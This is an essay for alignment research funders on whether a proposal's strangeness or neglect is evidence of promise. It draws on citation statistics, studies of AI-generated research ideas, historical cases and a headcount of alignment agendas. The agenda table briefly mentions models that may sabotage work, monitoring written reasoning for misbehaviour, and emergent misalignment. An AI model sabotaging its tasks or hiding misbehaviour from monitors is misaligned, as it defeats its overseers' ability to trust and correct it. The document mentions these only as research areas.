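Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the test works as well on strange proposals as on ordinary ones, and it may not. A reviewer who gives marks for originality under "content" counts the strangeness twice. A reviewer who has never seen the method before will find it harder to tell a sound argument from a broken one. In this example, a fairly small loss of accuracy in reviewing can cancel the advantage. If the test's ratio for strange proposals drops from 6 to below 3.5, a strange proposal that passes becomes a worse bet than an ordinary one that passes.

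The difference between 5% and 7% may not change any decision. The hypothetical $200,000 grant from earlier needed a 4% chance of success to beat leaving the money in the bank, and a 40% chance to beat the next proposal in the queue. Both 5% and 7% are above the first threshold and far below the second.

### When strangeness is a bad sign

If the two percentages are swapped, so that 20% of the fruitful proposals look strange and 30% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is two thirds. Then 10 strange proposals would succeed and 285 wouldn't, so strangeness lowers a proposal's chance of success from 5% to 3.4%. A strange proposal that passes the test of content still has about a 17% chance, three times that of an ordinary proposal that nobody has tested.

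The strong claim, that strangeness is evidence of promise, requires a ratio above 1 among proposals that otherwise look equally good, while the weak claim requires only a ratio of at least 1 among the same proposals.

One ratio also probably doesn't fit everything people call strange. In the first version of the example, the strange proposals might come in two sorts. Some combine known ideas in an unusual way, and 12 of these are fruitful and 76 are not. The others conflict with accepted results, and 3 of these are fruitful and 114 are not. The totals are still 15 and 190, so the overall ratio is still 1.5. But the ratio is 3 for the unusual combinations and 0.5 for the conflicts with accepted results, which makes their chances of being fruitful about 14% and under 3%. A grantmaker who knew only the overall ratio would underestimate the first sort and greatly overestimate the second.

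### What a citation advantage is worth

Nobody has measured these ratios for alignment proposals. The closest evidence comes from citation research. For example, Uzzi et al. found that mostly conventional papers with a few unusual pairings became hits almost twice as often as the average paper (9.11% against 5%).

That figure compares chances, but a likelihood ratio compares odds, which are hits divided by misses. The odds are 9.11/90.89, or about 0.100, for the favoured papers and 5/95, or about 0.053, for all papers. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, close to the 1.8 that comes from dividing the chances. The two numbers are close because hits are rare, so the number of misses is almost the same as the number of papers. The gap grows when hits are common. Shi and Evans counted the top 10% of papers as hits, and nearly half of their most surprising papers were hits. That is about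 five times the average chance, but the likelihood ratio is close to 9.

There are good reasons not to apply the 1.9 to a proposal with a 5% chance and conclude that its chance is now 9%. The 1.9 comes from papers with a conventional core. For papers that were unusual without one, the same calculation gives 1.07, which would move a 5% chance to 5.3%. Both figures also cover only projects that ended in a published paper.

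A proposal may never lead to a paper. If strange proposals lead to one half as often as ordinary proposals do, a twofold advantage for strange work among published papers disappears.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, calculated how large that loss would have to be to cancel the extra citations. They used about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked once they had appeared in the same article. Papers from conservative projects, which studied only known links, averaged 8.38 citations. Papers from riskier projects, which made at least one new link, averaged 11.00, and those from the riskiest, which brought in a new chemical, averaged 12.90.

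Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.76. So if a project with a new link is at least 76% as likely to produce a paper as a conservative one, it earns at least as many citations on average. For a project with a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the true chances are probably lower than that, though they could not measure them because their data don't include failed projects. If they are right, the conservative project is the better bet for anyone trying to collect citations. A funder who keeps records could check whether its strange grants produce something usable at least two thirds as often as its ordinary ones.

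Foster and colleagues also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes wrote papers with new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists did. This finding supplies only the numerator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often very successful scientists took risks. The denominator is how often unsuccessful scientists did, and some of them never published anything to count.

### The stories people retell

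The argument for strange ideas often rests less on statistics than on historical stories in which experts ridiculed an idea that turned out to be right. These stories have the same gap as the prize data, but it is worse because people choose which stories to repeat.

The first version of the example had 15 strange proposals that succeeded and 190 that failed. Suppose people retell two thirds of the successes and one in a hundred of the failures. They will tell about ten stories in which the outsider was right and two in which he or she was wrong. Someone who judges by these stories will think strange ideas succeed more than 80% of the time, when the true figure is 7%. The stories would sound much the same if strangeness were a bad sign. In the version with the percentages swapped, the same retelling rates would produce about seven stories of success and three of failure.

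Anecdotes also leave out ordinary successes, because it makes a dull story when a researcher tries the expected thing and it works. Yet 35 of the 50 fruitful proposals in the example were ordinary.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the point with a joke. The longer extract in *Top 12 Carl Sagan Quotes* shows him answering defenders of what he called "borderline beliefs", who like to bring up geniuses whom people once ridiculed. People laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, Sagan wrote, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the remark to page 34 of the 1980 edition of his book *Broca's Brain*. The remark is also attributed to other people, and WIST, a collection of quotations, mentions Martin Gardner and Michael Shermer.

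Sagan's complaint, in terms of Bayes' rule, is that people who are wrong are often ridiculed too. Even if experts had laughed at every genius in history, being laughed at would be weak evidence of genius, for the same reason that strangeness could never raise a proposal's chances above 21% in the example.

A bias in the other direction is harder to see. Some outsiders were right but nobody ever noticed, so they are missing from the stories along with the failures. Papers recognized only after decades show that good ideas can be overlooked, but not how many remain overlooked.

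### Judging novelty before the work is done

A proper test would have reviewers rate the novelty of each proposal, have people carry out the proposals regardless of the ratings, and then look at the results. A Stanford group has come closest to running such a test, to compare ideas from AI with ideas from people.

In the first stage of *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers who work on language models each wrote one project proposal. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so the wording wouldn't reveal the author, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones the AI had written.

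On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, while feasibility scores were about the same. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into halves, both halves put the same ideas near the top and the bottom 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same check on reviews of finished papers at a large AI conference gave 66%.

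Most of the experts (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the AI beat the experts' middling ideas on novelty, which is less impressive than the headline result suggests.

The second stage is more informative for a funder. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each choose a broad topic, then randomly assigned them a proposal within it. The AI had written 24 of the proposals and the experts 19, but the researchers didn't know which were which. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing the source of the ideas.

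| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

(The scores before execution cover only these 43 ideas, so they differ slightly from the first study's averages.)

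The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The experts' ideas dropped only on the overall score, by about 0.6. The difference between the two declines is statistically significant. The experts' ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

This is partly because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and many assumed it would. The second group had results, and wrote about missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and gains too small to matter. Some of the AI proposals were also too ambitious for a three-month project. One included a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which excited the first reviewers. The researcher who got the project replaced the speakers with an automatic score, and the second reviewers marked it down for having no human evaluation.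 Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but excluding them doesn't change the findings.

The comparison between AI and expert ideas is a little misleading on the question of strangeness, because the two groups differed in authorship as well as novelty, and the fall may have more to do with the author. A fairer test is to compare ideas within each group, and there the proposals that reviewers found most novel did not keep their lead. The correlation between an idea's novelty scores before and after the work was −0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the experts'. A reviewer reading a proposal apparently couldn't tell how novel the finished work would look to the next reviewer, let alone how good it would be. If judged novelty has no relation to the outcome, its likelihood ratio is 1.

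That is too much to conclude from 24 ideas in one group and 19 in the other, because noise could easily hide a moderate correlation in samples that small. The study also has limits for an alignment funder. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, a small part of one field, and Si and colleagues had asked for ideas that someone could finish in three months. A strange alignment agenda might need years before anyone could score it fairly. The AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old, so their low final scores are poor evidence about what current models would propose. The outcome was another set of review scores, which doesn't show whether other people used the results.

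In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) checked ideas against later papers at the second stage instead of using reviewers. An AI model wrote 200 ideas, half of them after looking up papers from before June 2023. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and gave an idea a high score if it closely matched one that became well cited or appeared at a leading conference. A second AI model rated the ideas for novelty. Among the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, those rated more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Among the other 100, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

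At face value, the likelihood ratio here is below 1. Many of the ideas that sounded novel were grand and vague. One proposed a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI agents; the AI judge gave it 8 out of 10, and it matched no later paper. But the scoring is nearly circular as a test of neglected ideas, because an idea gets zero, however good it is, if nobody published something similar within 30 months. Jiang accepts that this favours conformity. The model that generated the ideas was also trained on text up to December 2023, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

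### Unusual one at a time

In the first study, Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their system produced on each topic were distinct. A reviewer who saw one idea alone could find it fresh even if it was one of twenty near-copies.

Newer models show a related pattern. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave those works' titles and abstracts to nine AI models and asked for a new idea. Then they sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap each was meant to fill.

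Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. When Chen and colleagues summarized each idea in one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" for 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of an existing method, or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers didn't help, and letting them reason for longer made them connect separate lines of work more often.

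The human ideas in this comparison came from published papers, so they had passed peer review and probably been rethought several times, while the AI had one attempt. An AI model also did the sorting, though its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample. The study doesn't show that bridging ideas are bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more specific than the human papers about the problem it meant to solve, and it still favored bridging ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) used a different method and found a smaller gap, with AI-written ideas covering 7.5% less ground than human papers in the same research areas.

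A chatbot can now produce in seconds the kind of unusual source combination that the citation studies measured, which could change the likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-written applications raise the share of unfruitful proposals that look strange from 20% to 40%, while the share among fruitful ones stays at 30%. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and a strange proposal's chance of being fruitful drops from 7.3% to 3.8%, below the base rate. Uzzi et al. took their hit rates from papers of the 1990s, when researchers had to read their way into a second field before borrowing from it. That effort may be part of why unusual combinations were a good sign.

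## Finding out why a direction is neglected

Researchers leave a direction alone when they have never noticed it, but also when they have looked into it and found nothing worth pursuing. Applicants with strange ideas often cite the lack of other researchers as a reason to fund them. It could as easily be a reason to refuse, so a grantmaker has to find out why so few people work on the idea.

### Six causes and the evidence for each

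*Delayed Recognition* lists eight causes that scholars have proposed for late recognition, including information overload, authors who communicate or promote their ideas badly, low standing in the scientific hierarchy, and conflict with existing theory and data. Because the list explains why good ideas were recognized late, it leaves out the possibility that an idea was neglected because it was wrong. A reviewer who doesn't yet know whether an idea is good has to consider that possibility as well.

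| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | What a grant could do |
|---|---|---|
| The needed tool or data did not exist | Earlier authors named what they lacked, and it has since arrived or become cheap | Pay for the work now, or for the tool if it is still missing |
| The users are in another discipline | Specialists at home shrug, while outsiders ask for the result or cite it | Pay someone to carry the work across |
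| Careers punish the work | Capable people left after losing grants or jobs, and had no technical reason to stop | Pay salaries for long enough to finish something |
| Someone tried it and it failed | Negative results exist, or former participants can describe what went wrong | Very little, unless the proposal changes whatever caused the failure |
| Nobody can check its claims | The author can't name a result that would count as failure | Pay only for designing a test |
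| Few people know of it | Experts hear it for the first time and have no ready objection | Pay for a clear write-up and a small trial |

Applicants tend to prefer the explanation that nobody has thought of the idea, which is also the easiest to test. The reviewer can describe the idea to four or five specialists. If they have to stop and think, it may be new to them. If they all raise the same objection within a minute, they already know the idea, and the reviewer should find out whether the applicant has an answer. Failed attempts are harder to trace because people seldom write them up, so it helps to find someone who used to work on the problem and ask why they stopped.

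A direction can be neglected for several reasons at once, and one reason can look like another. For example, researchers who lack the right tool get weak results, then lose grants, and then leave. Someone who hears only about the lost grants will blame the grant panels rather than the missing tool.

A missing tool can hold up even famous authors. In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics could not be a complete description of reality. The paper led to a long dispute with Niels Bohr and a headline in the *New York Times*, but nobody could test the argument, as Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) recounts. In 1964 John Bell worked out what an experiment would have to measure. Experiments in the 1970s suffered from poor equipment, but better lasers made a clear answer possible in the early 1980s, and it went against Einstein. Citations to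 the 1935 paper rose sharply only after that.

Osamu Shimomura's work was neglected for a different reason. It was sound, but the people who needed it were working on other animals. In 1962 his team reported a jellyfish protein that glows green under ultraviolet light, and he later admitted that he hadn't known of any use for it. In the early 1990s Martin Chalfie, who studied worms, thought of putting the protein's gene into other organisms, where the glow could show what was happening inside living cells. Biologists now use the protein routinely.

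### How often ignored papers turn out to matter

Citation records give a rough idea of how often a lack of attention is a good sign, as it seems to be in cases like these.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, and Wolfgang Glänzel checked about half a million papers from 1980. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), they concluded that nearly all significant research is cited often within three to five years.

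Researchers sometimes tell evaluators that nobody cites them because they are ahead of their time. van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, calls this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose work on plant heredity took other scientists 34 years to recognize. To find out how often such claims come true, he looked for papers that were rarely cited for years and then cited often. Of about a million papers published in 1988, only 48, or about 0.005%, averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. Raising the limit for the quiet years to two citations a year adds another 311 papers. People usually quote van Raan's rate as about 0.01%, but his own estimate for less extreme cases is 100 to 1,000 papers a year, or 0.01% to 0.1%.

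He also fitted an equation to the counts:

$$N \propto s^{-2.7} \cdot c_s^{\,2.5} \cdot c_w^{-6.6}$$

Here *N* is the number of such papers, *s* is the length of the quiet period, *c_s* is the citation rate during it, and *c_w* is the rate afterwards. Doubling the quiet period cuts the number of papers by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the later citation rate cuts it by a factor of nearly 100. Most late recognition is therefore modest, and dramatic cases are extremely rare.

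These rates are shares of all papers, but a grantmaker looking at an ignored idea needs the share of ignored papers that later take off. In medicine, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts this at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited for five years, of which 52, or about one in 19,000, then averaged at least five citations a year over the next two. The figures differ partly because the studies use different cutoffs, but both suggest that a lack of attention is very weak evidence that people have missed something important. Both figures leave out good papers that nobody has picked up yet.

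Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that all such rates depend on arbitrary thresholds. They proposed a score without any, the beauty coefficient *B*. It starts from a graph of a paper's citations per year, with a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations grow steadily stays on the line, while one with late recognition stays far below it and then jumps. The score adds up the yearly gaps between the line and the actual citations, after dividing each gap by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

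$$L_t = c_0 + \frac{t}{t_m}\,(c_{t_m} - c_0), \qquad B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{L_t - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

In the formula, *c_t* is the number of citations at age *t*, *L_t* is the height of the line at that age, and *t_m* is the age at which the paper reached its peak. Take an invented paper that peaks after five years:

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
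| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Gap after division | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 13, so *B* is 13. A paper that received no citations for 49 years and ten in its fiftieth would score 245, and one that peaked in its first year would score zero.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers. The scores ranged from slightly below zero to 11,600, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from other papers. Any estimate of how common sleeping beauties are therefore depends on a chosen cut-off and isn't a measured rate. Lin and colleagues take the top 0.1% and call this ten times the older estimate, while an article in Works in Progress says the same study raised the estimate at least a hundredfold.

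A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces has the highest score. Its citations rose sharply in 2002, when it became relevant to water purification. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ranks second. Researchers rediscovered it when they wanted to make graphene.

Other disciplines had a large part in this. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own subject. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small group split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted his data for a different purpose, as a standard test for programs that look for communities in a network.

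Some of the top papers were never really neglected. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper scores 3,978 and seems to have been ignored for a century, but Works in Progress points out that it introduced principal component analysis, which statisticians taught and used for decades without citing him. The same is true of the papers behind Fisher's exact test and the Monte Carlo method. A reviewer could likewise mistake an alignment technique for a neglected one if companies use it without publishing.

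Ke and colleagues did not offer a way to predict which ignored papers will later become widely cited. They note that the usual models of citation can't predict this either, because in those models a paper that gets few citations early on keeps getting few. When they randomly reshuffled the citations in a physics database, no paper scored above 30, while one paper in the real data scored 1,722. Something other than chance produces the late bursts of citations, and they left the mechanism to further work.

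### What novel papers wait for

Novel papers take longer than others to become hits. Wang and colleagues, writing for VoxEU, measured a paper's novelty by the new journal pairings in its references. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the top 1% by citations when citations were counted over less than three years. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers were behind for the first five years and had a clear advantage only after nine. Some AI safety funders think they have less time than that. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles), so they started with a smaller audience.

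Lin and colleagues found a similar delay. Papers with unusual sources kept getting new bursts of citations more than ten years after publication, whereas citations to conventional papers levelled off within a decade. But the correlation between how atypical a paper was and how late it was recognised was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Knowing that a paper is strange therefore hardly helps predict whether it is a sleeping beauty.

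The delay also depends on who is reading. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that novel biomedical papers got their first citation in a patent sooner than other papers. It attributes this to their covering less popular topics, where there is less competition for inventors' attention. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* reports that more than half of sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering concern practical applications. If an applicant claims that the field has ignored an idea, it may be worth asking whether engineers have ignored it too.

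Researchers who study late recognition call the paper that draws attention to a sleeping beauty its "prince". In van Raan's most extreme case, Larry Romans published a model in string theory in 1986, and for ten years only he cited it. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon it described. One of Polchinski's colleagues remembered the old paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara. String theorists had a use for the model by then, but the citation still depended on this colleague remembering the paper.

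Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition also attracted little notice for about 26 years, until van Raan's paper made the subject popular. Of the 187 citations Garfield's article has received since then, 141 come from papers that also cite van Raan, according to *Forsaking your own*.

A prince is hard to recognize except in hindsight. *Storyteller* (Miura and Sakata, 2022) therefore looks at papers that cite both the sleeping beauty and its prince before the burst begins. These papers might give an earlier warning, but finding them still requires knowing which two papers to watch.

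In most of these cases something changed outside the neglected work: an instrument improved, a gene became available, or another field ran into the same problem. So a reviewer can reasonably ask an applicant what has changed since people last looked at the idea. If nothing has, the applicant needs some other reason to expect a different result.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks fit the missing-tool explanation well, though not perfectly. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Nature* how to train networks with several layers by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. By the late 1990s most of machine learning had moved on to other methods. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that many people thought training would get stuck in poor solutions, a problem that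 turned out to be rare in large networks. All three had kept working on neural networks while most of the field neglected them, and were later proved right, so their account may be one-sided.

The turning point was a 2012 competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) failed to include the right label in its five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its basic design dated from the 1980s. It used a few newer techniques, but the big differences were 1.2 million labelled training pictures and two graphics cards, which took five or six days to train it. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster chips and larger datasets alone would improve the results further.

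A reviewer in 2005 would have had some evidence that neural networks were promising. They already worked where data was plentiful, and by the end of the 1990s a system built on LeCun's networks was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States. But the reviewer would also have met capable people with a clear technical objection, and nobody had the hardware to prove them wrong. During those years, a small programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research brought several of the remaining enthusiasts together. Small-scale support like this seems about right while a tool is missing, because it keeps the expertise alive, and larger spending can wait until the tool exists.

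### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn messenger RNA into a medicine. Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins, so in principle doctors could use it to make a patient's body produce any protein. Her grant applications kept failing, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She stayed and began working with the immunologist Drew Weissman.

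In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, Weissman and two colleagues showed that RNA stopped activating immune sensors when they replaced some of its building blocks with slightly modified ones. Both main mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 use a modification of this kind, and Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

Karikó's case is the best-known recent example of a career system punishing good work, but the punishment wasn't the only cause of the neglect. According to the Nobel Assembly's press release for the 2023 prize, people considered lab-made mRNA unstable and hard to deliver, and it caused inflammation. *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (Dolgin, 2021) describes how Merck tried to make an mRNA flu vaccine in the early 1990s but gave up because it was expensive and difficult to manufacture. So a panel that turned Karikó down in 1995 could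 have given respectable reasons.

But those reasons were specific, and a modest laboratory could work on at least one of them. Karikó and Weissman could change the RNA and measure whether inflammation went down. If an applicant's career has suffered, the reviewer should look for an obstacle of this sort and a plan for overcoming it. A damaged career alone is poor evidence that a direction is promising, because universities push out many researchers who fail to win grants, and few of them go on to win a Nobel Prize.

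### Stomach bacteria, cold fusion and the quality of a failed test

In 1983 and 1984, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported in *The Lancet* finding curved bacteria in the stomachs of people with gastritis and ulcers. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and developed gastritis. In the popular version of the story, the medical establishment treated them as outcasts for years because everyone believed that stress and acid caused ulcers.

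Kimball Atwood, a physician, calls this a myth in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004). Other groups soon looked for the bacteria and found them. Doctors changed their treatment over about a decade, after trials showed that ulcers seldom came back once antibiotics had killed the bacteria, and in 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics. The philosopher Paul Thagard also considers both the early doubts and the later acceptance reasonable given the evidence at the time. Marshall did meet some resistance. An Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected his abstract for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. But ten years from a first report to a new standard treatment isn't slow for medicine.

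Doctors had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none, and most people lost interest for almost 30 years. Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, uses this as an example of a field that settled a question too early because of one misleading result. Palmer's stain showed these bacteria poorly, while Warren used a silver stain that made them stand out. A reviewer in 1980 would have found Palmer's large negative study and might well have stopped there, but should have asked whether his method could have detected the bacteria if they had been present.

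Cold fusion fares much worse under that kind of scrutiny. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the excess heat to nuclear fusion. Fusion on that scale should have released enough radiation to kill anyone standing nearby. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and well-equipped groups at Caltech and MIT found nothing. By November a US Department of Energy panel had advised against a special research programme.

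Several funders have paid for the fair test that supporters of cold fusion have long said it never had. Japan's government ran a programme in the 1990s that ended without a confirmed effect. From 2015 Google put about $10 million into a project with some 30 researchers. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette et al., 2019) reports that the project found no sign of the claimed effects. The researchers had trouble packing as much hydrogen into the palladium as supporters think necessary, so they could not rule the effect out completely. In 2023 an agency of the US Department of Energy gave another $10 million to eight projects on the subject.

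That remaining doubt shows how a failed idea can turn into one that nobody can check. Each time a cold fusion experiment finds nothing, someone can say that the metal was impure or held too little hydrogen. Many groups had instruments that would have detected the effect, but the successes never became reliable. By contrast, any hospital with an endoscope and the right stain could test the claim about stomach bacteria within weeks, and the results agreed.

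The Google project did produce better measuring equipment and some new materials science. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported that loading a palladium target with deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, raised the fusion rate under a particle beam by about 15%. The process is conventional physics and yields far less energy than it uses. A funder might still count it as a return on the $10 million, though not the return that supporters of cold fusion promised.

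### Who works on what in alignment

The most recent headcount of alignment agendas is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It estimates how many full-time researchers each agenda has, counting part-time work as a fraction. A selection:

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's training until its behaviour improves | More than 500 |
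| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a model performs | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI produce work with a proof that it meets a safety specification | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 |
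| "Neglected approaches" | Look for overlooked ideas and build prototypes | 15 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works if it has enough resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict a model's rare behaviour from its mechanisms | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how different minds arrive at the same concepts | 1–10 |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | Study human social instincts as a model for AI | 1–5 |
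| Human inductive biases | Look for common ground in how people and AI systems learn | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means to align them | 3 |

The numbers are rough. Some ranges span a factor of ten, and Arb gives no figure for debate or agent foundations, two of the better-known theoretical agendas. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admit that they mostly capture work already clear enough to write a paper about, so earlier-stage proposals probably aren't in the data. Errors are also easiest to miss in small agendas. In the comments on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio pointed out that the entry on neglected approaches listed three papers under invented titles and a critique that did not exist. The current version has different titles and no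 critique.

Iterative alignment has more than 160 times as many people as the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three. That doesn't make the smaller agenda neglected, since three people could be the right number or even too many. The six causes help here, though the public record supports only a first guess in each case.

Funders already know about the learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads. Arb lists four funders, including Coefficient Giving and UK AISI. The agenda is more likely neglected because few people know the mathematics it requires and its claims take years to check. In that case, more money would help only if an applicant could name the people it would pay.

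Brainlike-AGI safety is mostly the work of Steve Byrnes and depends on finding out how certain circuits in the human brain function. Many of the people who could judge or extend it are neuroscientists. A reviewer could ask a few of them whether they have heard of it. If they haven't, and they find its research questions sensible, a grant to bring some of them into the field might do more than a grant for a second alignment researcher.

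Guaranteed-safe AI may be neglected because a tool it needs has been missing. It needs AI systems that can write both a precise specification and a program that provably meets it. Arb's list of recent work includes a benchmark for that skill. This kind of explanation goes out of date when the tool becomes available, so a reviewer should check what current models can do rather than rely on an objection from 2023.

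Sparse coding has partly failed. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published negative results on its practical usefulness and gave the work lower priority, though Arb still counted 50 to 100 people working on it and 44 publications or posts that year. If the field shrinks, somebody will eventually send a funder a proposal that calls sparse coding neglected. The reviewer should then find out which tests the method failed and whether the new version would pass them.

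Some odd ideas attract other researchers quickly. In early 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect they named emergent misalignment. By the end of the year Arb estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it and listed 17 pieces of work. The finding was surprising, but other groups could test it quickly on models they already had. A good idea that is this easy to check probably won't be overlooked for many years, so a reviewer should be more suspicious of an old, small agenda if its claims would be easy to test.

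AE Studio, which looks for neglected approaches, gives priority to methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. AI companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such a method, and they have far more staff than AE Studio's estimated 15. An applicant who claims to have found one should be able to explain why no company has. Perhaps nobody there has thought of it, or perhaps it works only on small models. The applicant could learn of a limitation like that from an afternoon's reading if a company had published it, or from a conversation with a former employee if it hadn't.

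## Screening out cranks without losing good outsiders

It can take days to find out why a direction is neglected, and a funder with an open call can't do that for every application. Some applications come from cranks, who make large claims and don't respond to the field's evidence or criticism. To set those aside quickly, a reviewer can look at the author's manner or at the content of the claims. Signs of manner include words in capitals, complaints of persecution and a missing affiliation. Tests of content check whether the claims contradict one another, predict anything or conflict with a theorem.

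Anyone can check in a minute whether someone writes like a member of a field, even without knowing the field. But people pick up that way of writing by working in the field, so good outsiders often lack it, as cranks do.

### What the checklists measure

Scientists and science writers have listed the symptoms of cranks for about seventy years. One of the best-known lists, in Martin Gardner's 1957 book *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, is almost entirely about how cranks behave. Gardner's typical crank is a "hermit scientist" who works alone and, as Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* recounts, grows more convinced when other scientists ignore him. According to Skepticblog's *Martin Gardner's Signs of a Crank* (2010), he thinks his colleagues are stupid, blames his rejections on a conspiracy and likes to attack the biggest names, usually Einstein. Gardner admitted that some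 of these people were brilliant and knew their subject well. A complaint of bad treatment also doesn't identify a crank on its own, because some people really are treated badly, as Katalin Karikó was when the University of Pennsylvania demoted her.

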